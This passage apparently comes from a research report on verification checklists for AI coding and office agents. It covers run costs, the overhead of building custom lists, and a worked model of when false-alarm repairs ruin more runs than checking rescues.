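The direct cost of the checks was small. In the first round with Claude Code, running all 50 tasks cost $26.38 with no added checks, $24.58 with the fixed list and $27.24 with the custom one. Because the agents also solved more tasks with the checks, the cost per solved task fell from $0.88 to $0.72 with the fixed list and $0.78 with the custom one. The median session took 434 seconds both without added checks and with the fixed list, and 470 seconds with the custom list.

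These figures exclude the work of building the custom list, which takes at least 17 calls to a language model before the agreement tests begin. A team that uses the same list for thousands of runs can ignore these calls, but they matter to a user with one unusual task, who also wouldn't have earlier runs to build a list from. For that user the fixed list is more practical, and the results contain little evidence that it is much worse.

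False alarms are potentially more expensive, because an agent that "repairs" sound work may spoil it. Let *f* be the share of runs with a real failure, *h* the hit rate, *r* the chance that a repair rescues a correctly flagged run, *a* the false alarm rate and *b* the chance that an unnecessary repair ruins a sound run. Checking increases the number of successful runs only if

*f* × *h* × *r* > (1 − *f*) × *a* × *b*

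Suppose the agent flags 60% of bad runs and rescues half of those, and flags 25% of sound runs and ruins a fifth of those. If 40% of runs are bad, checking 1,000 runs rescues 120 and ruins 30. If only 10% are bad, it rescues 30 and ruins 45. With these invented figures, checking ruins more runs than it rescues when fewer than about 14% are bad. A check that helps a weak agent could therefore harm a stronger one that has fewer bad runs, even if the check is equally good at telling bad runs from sound ones for both agents.

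None of these studies measured *b*. Haiku 4.5 answered ten office questions correctly only without the list. Unnecessary repairs may have ruined its runs with the list, but two attempts at the same question can also differ by chance. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could save each run just before a checkpoint, continue it several times with the check and several times without, and compare the success rates.
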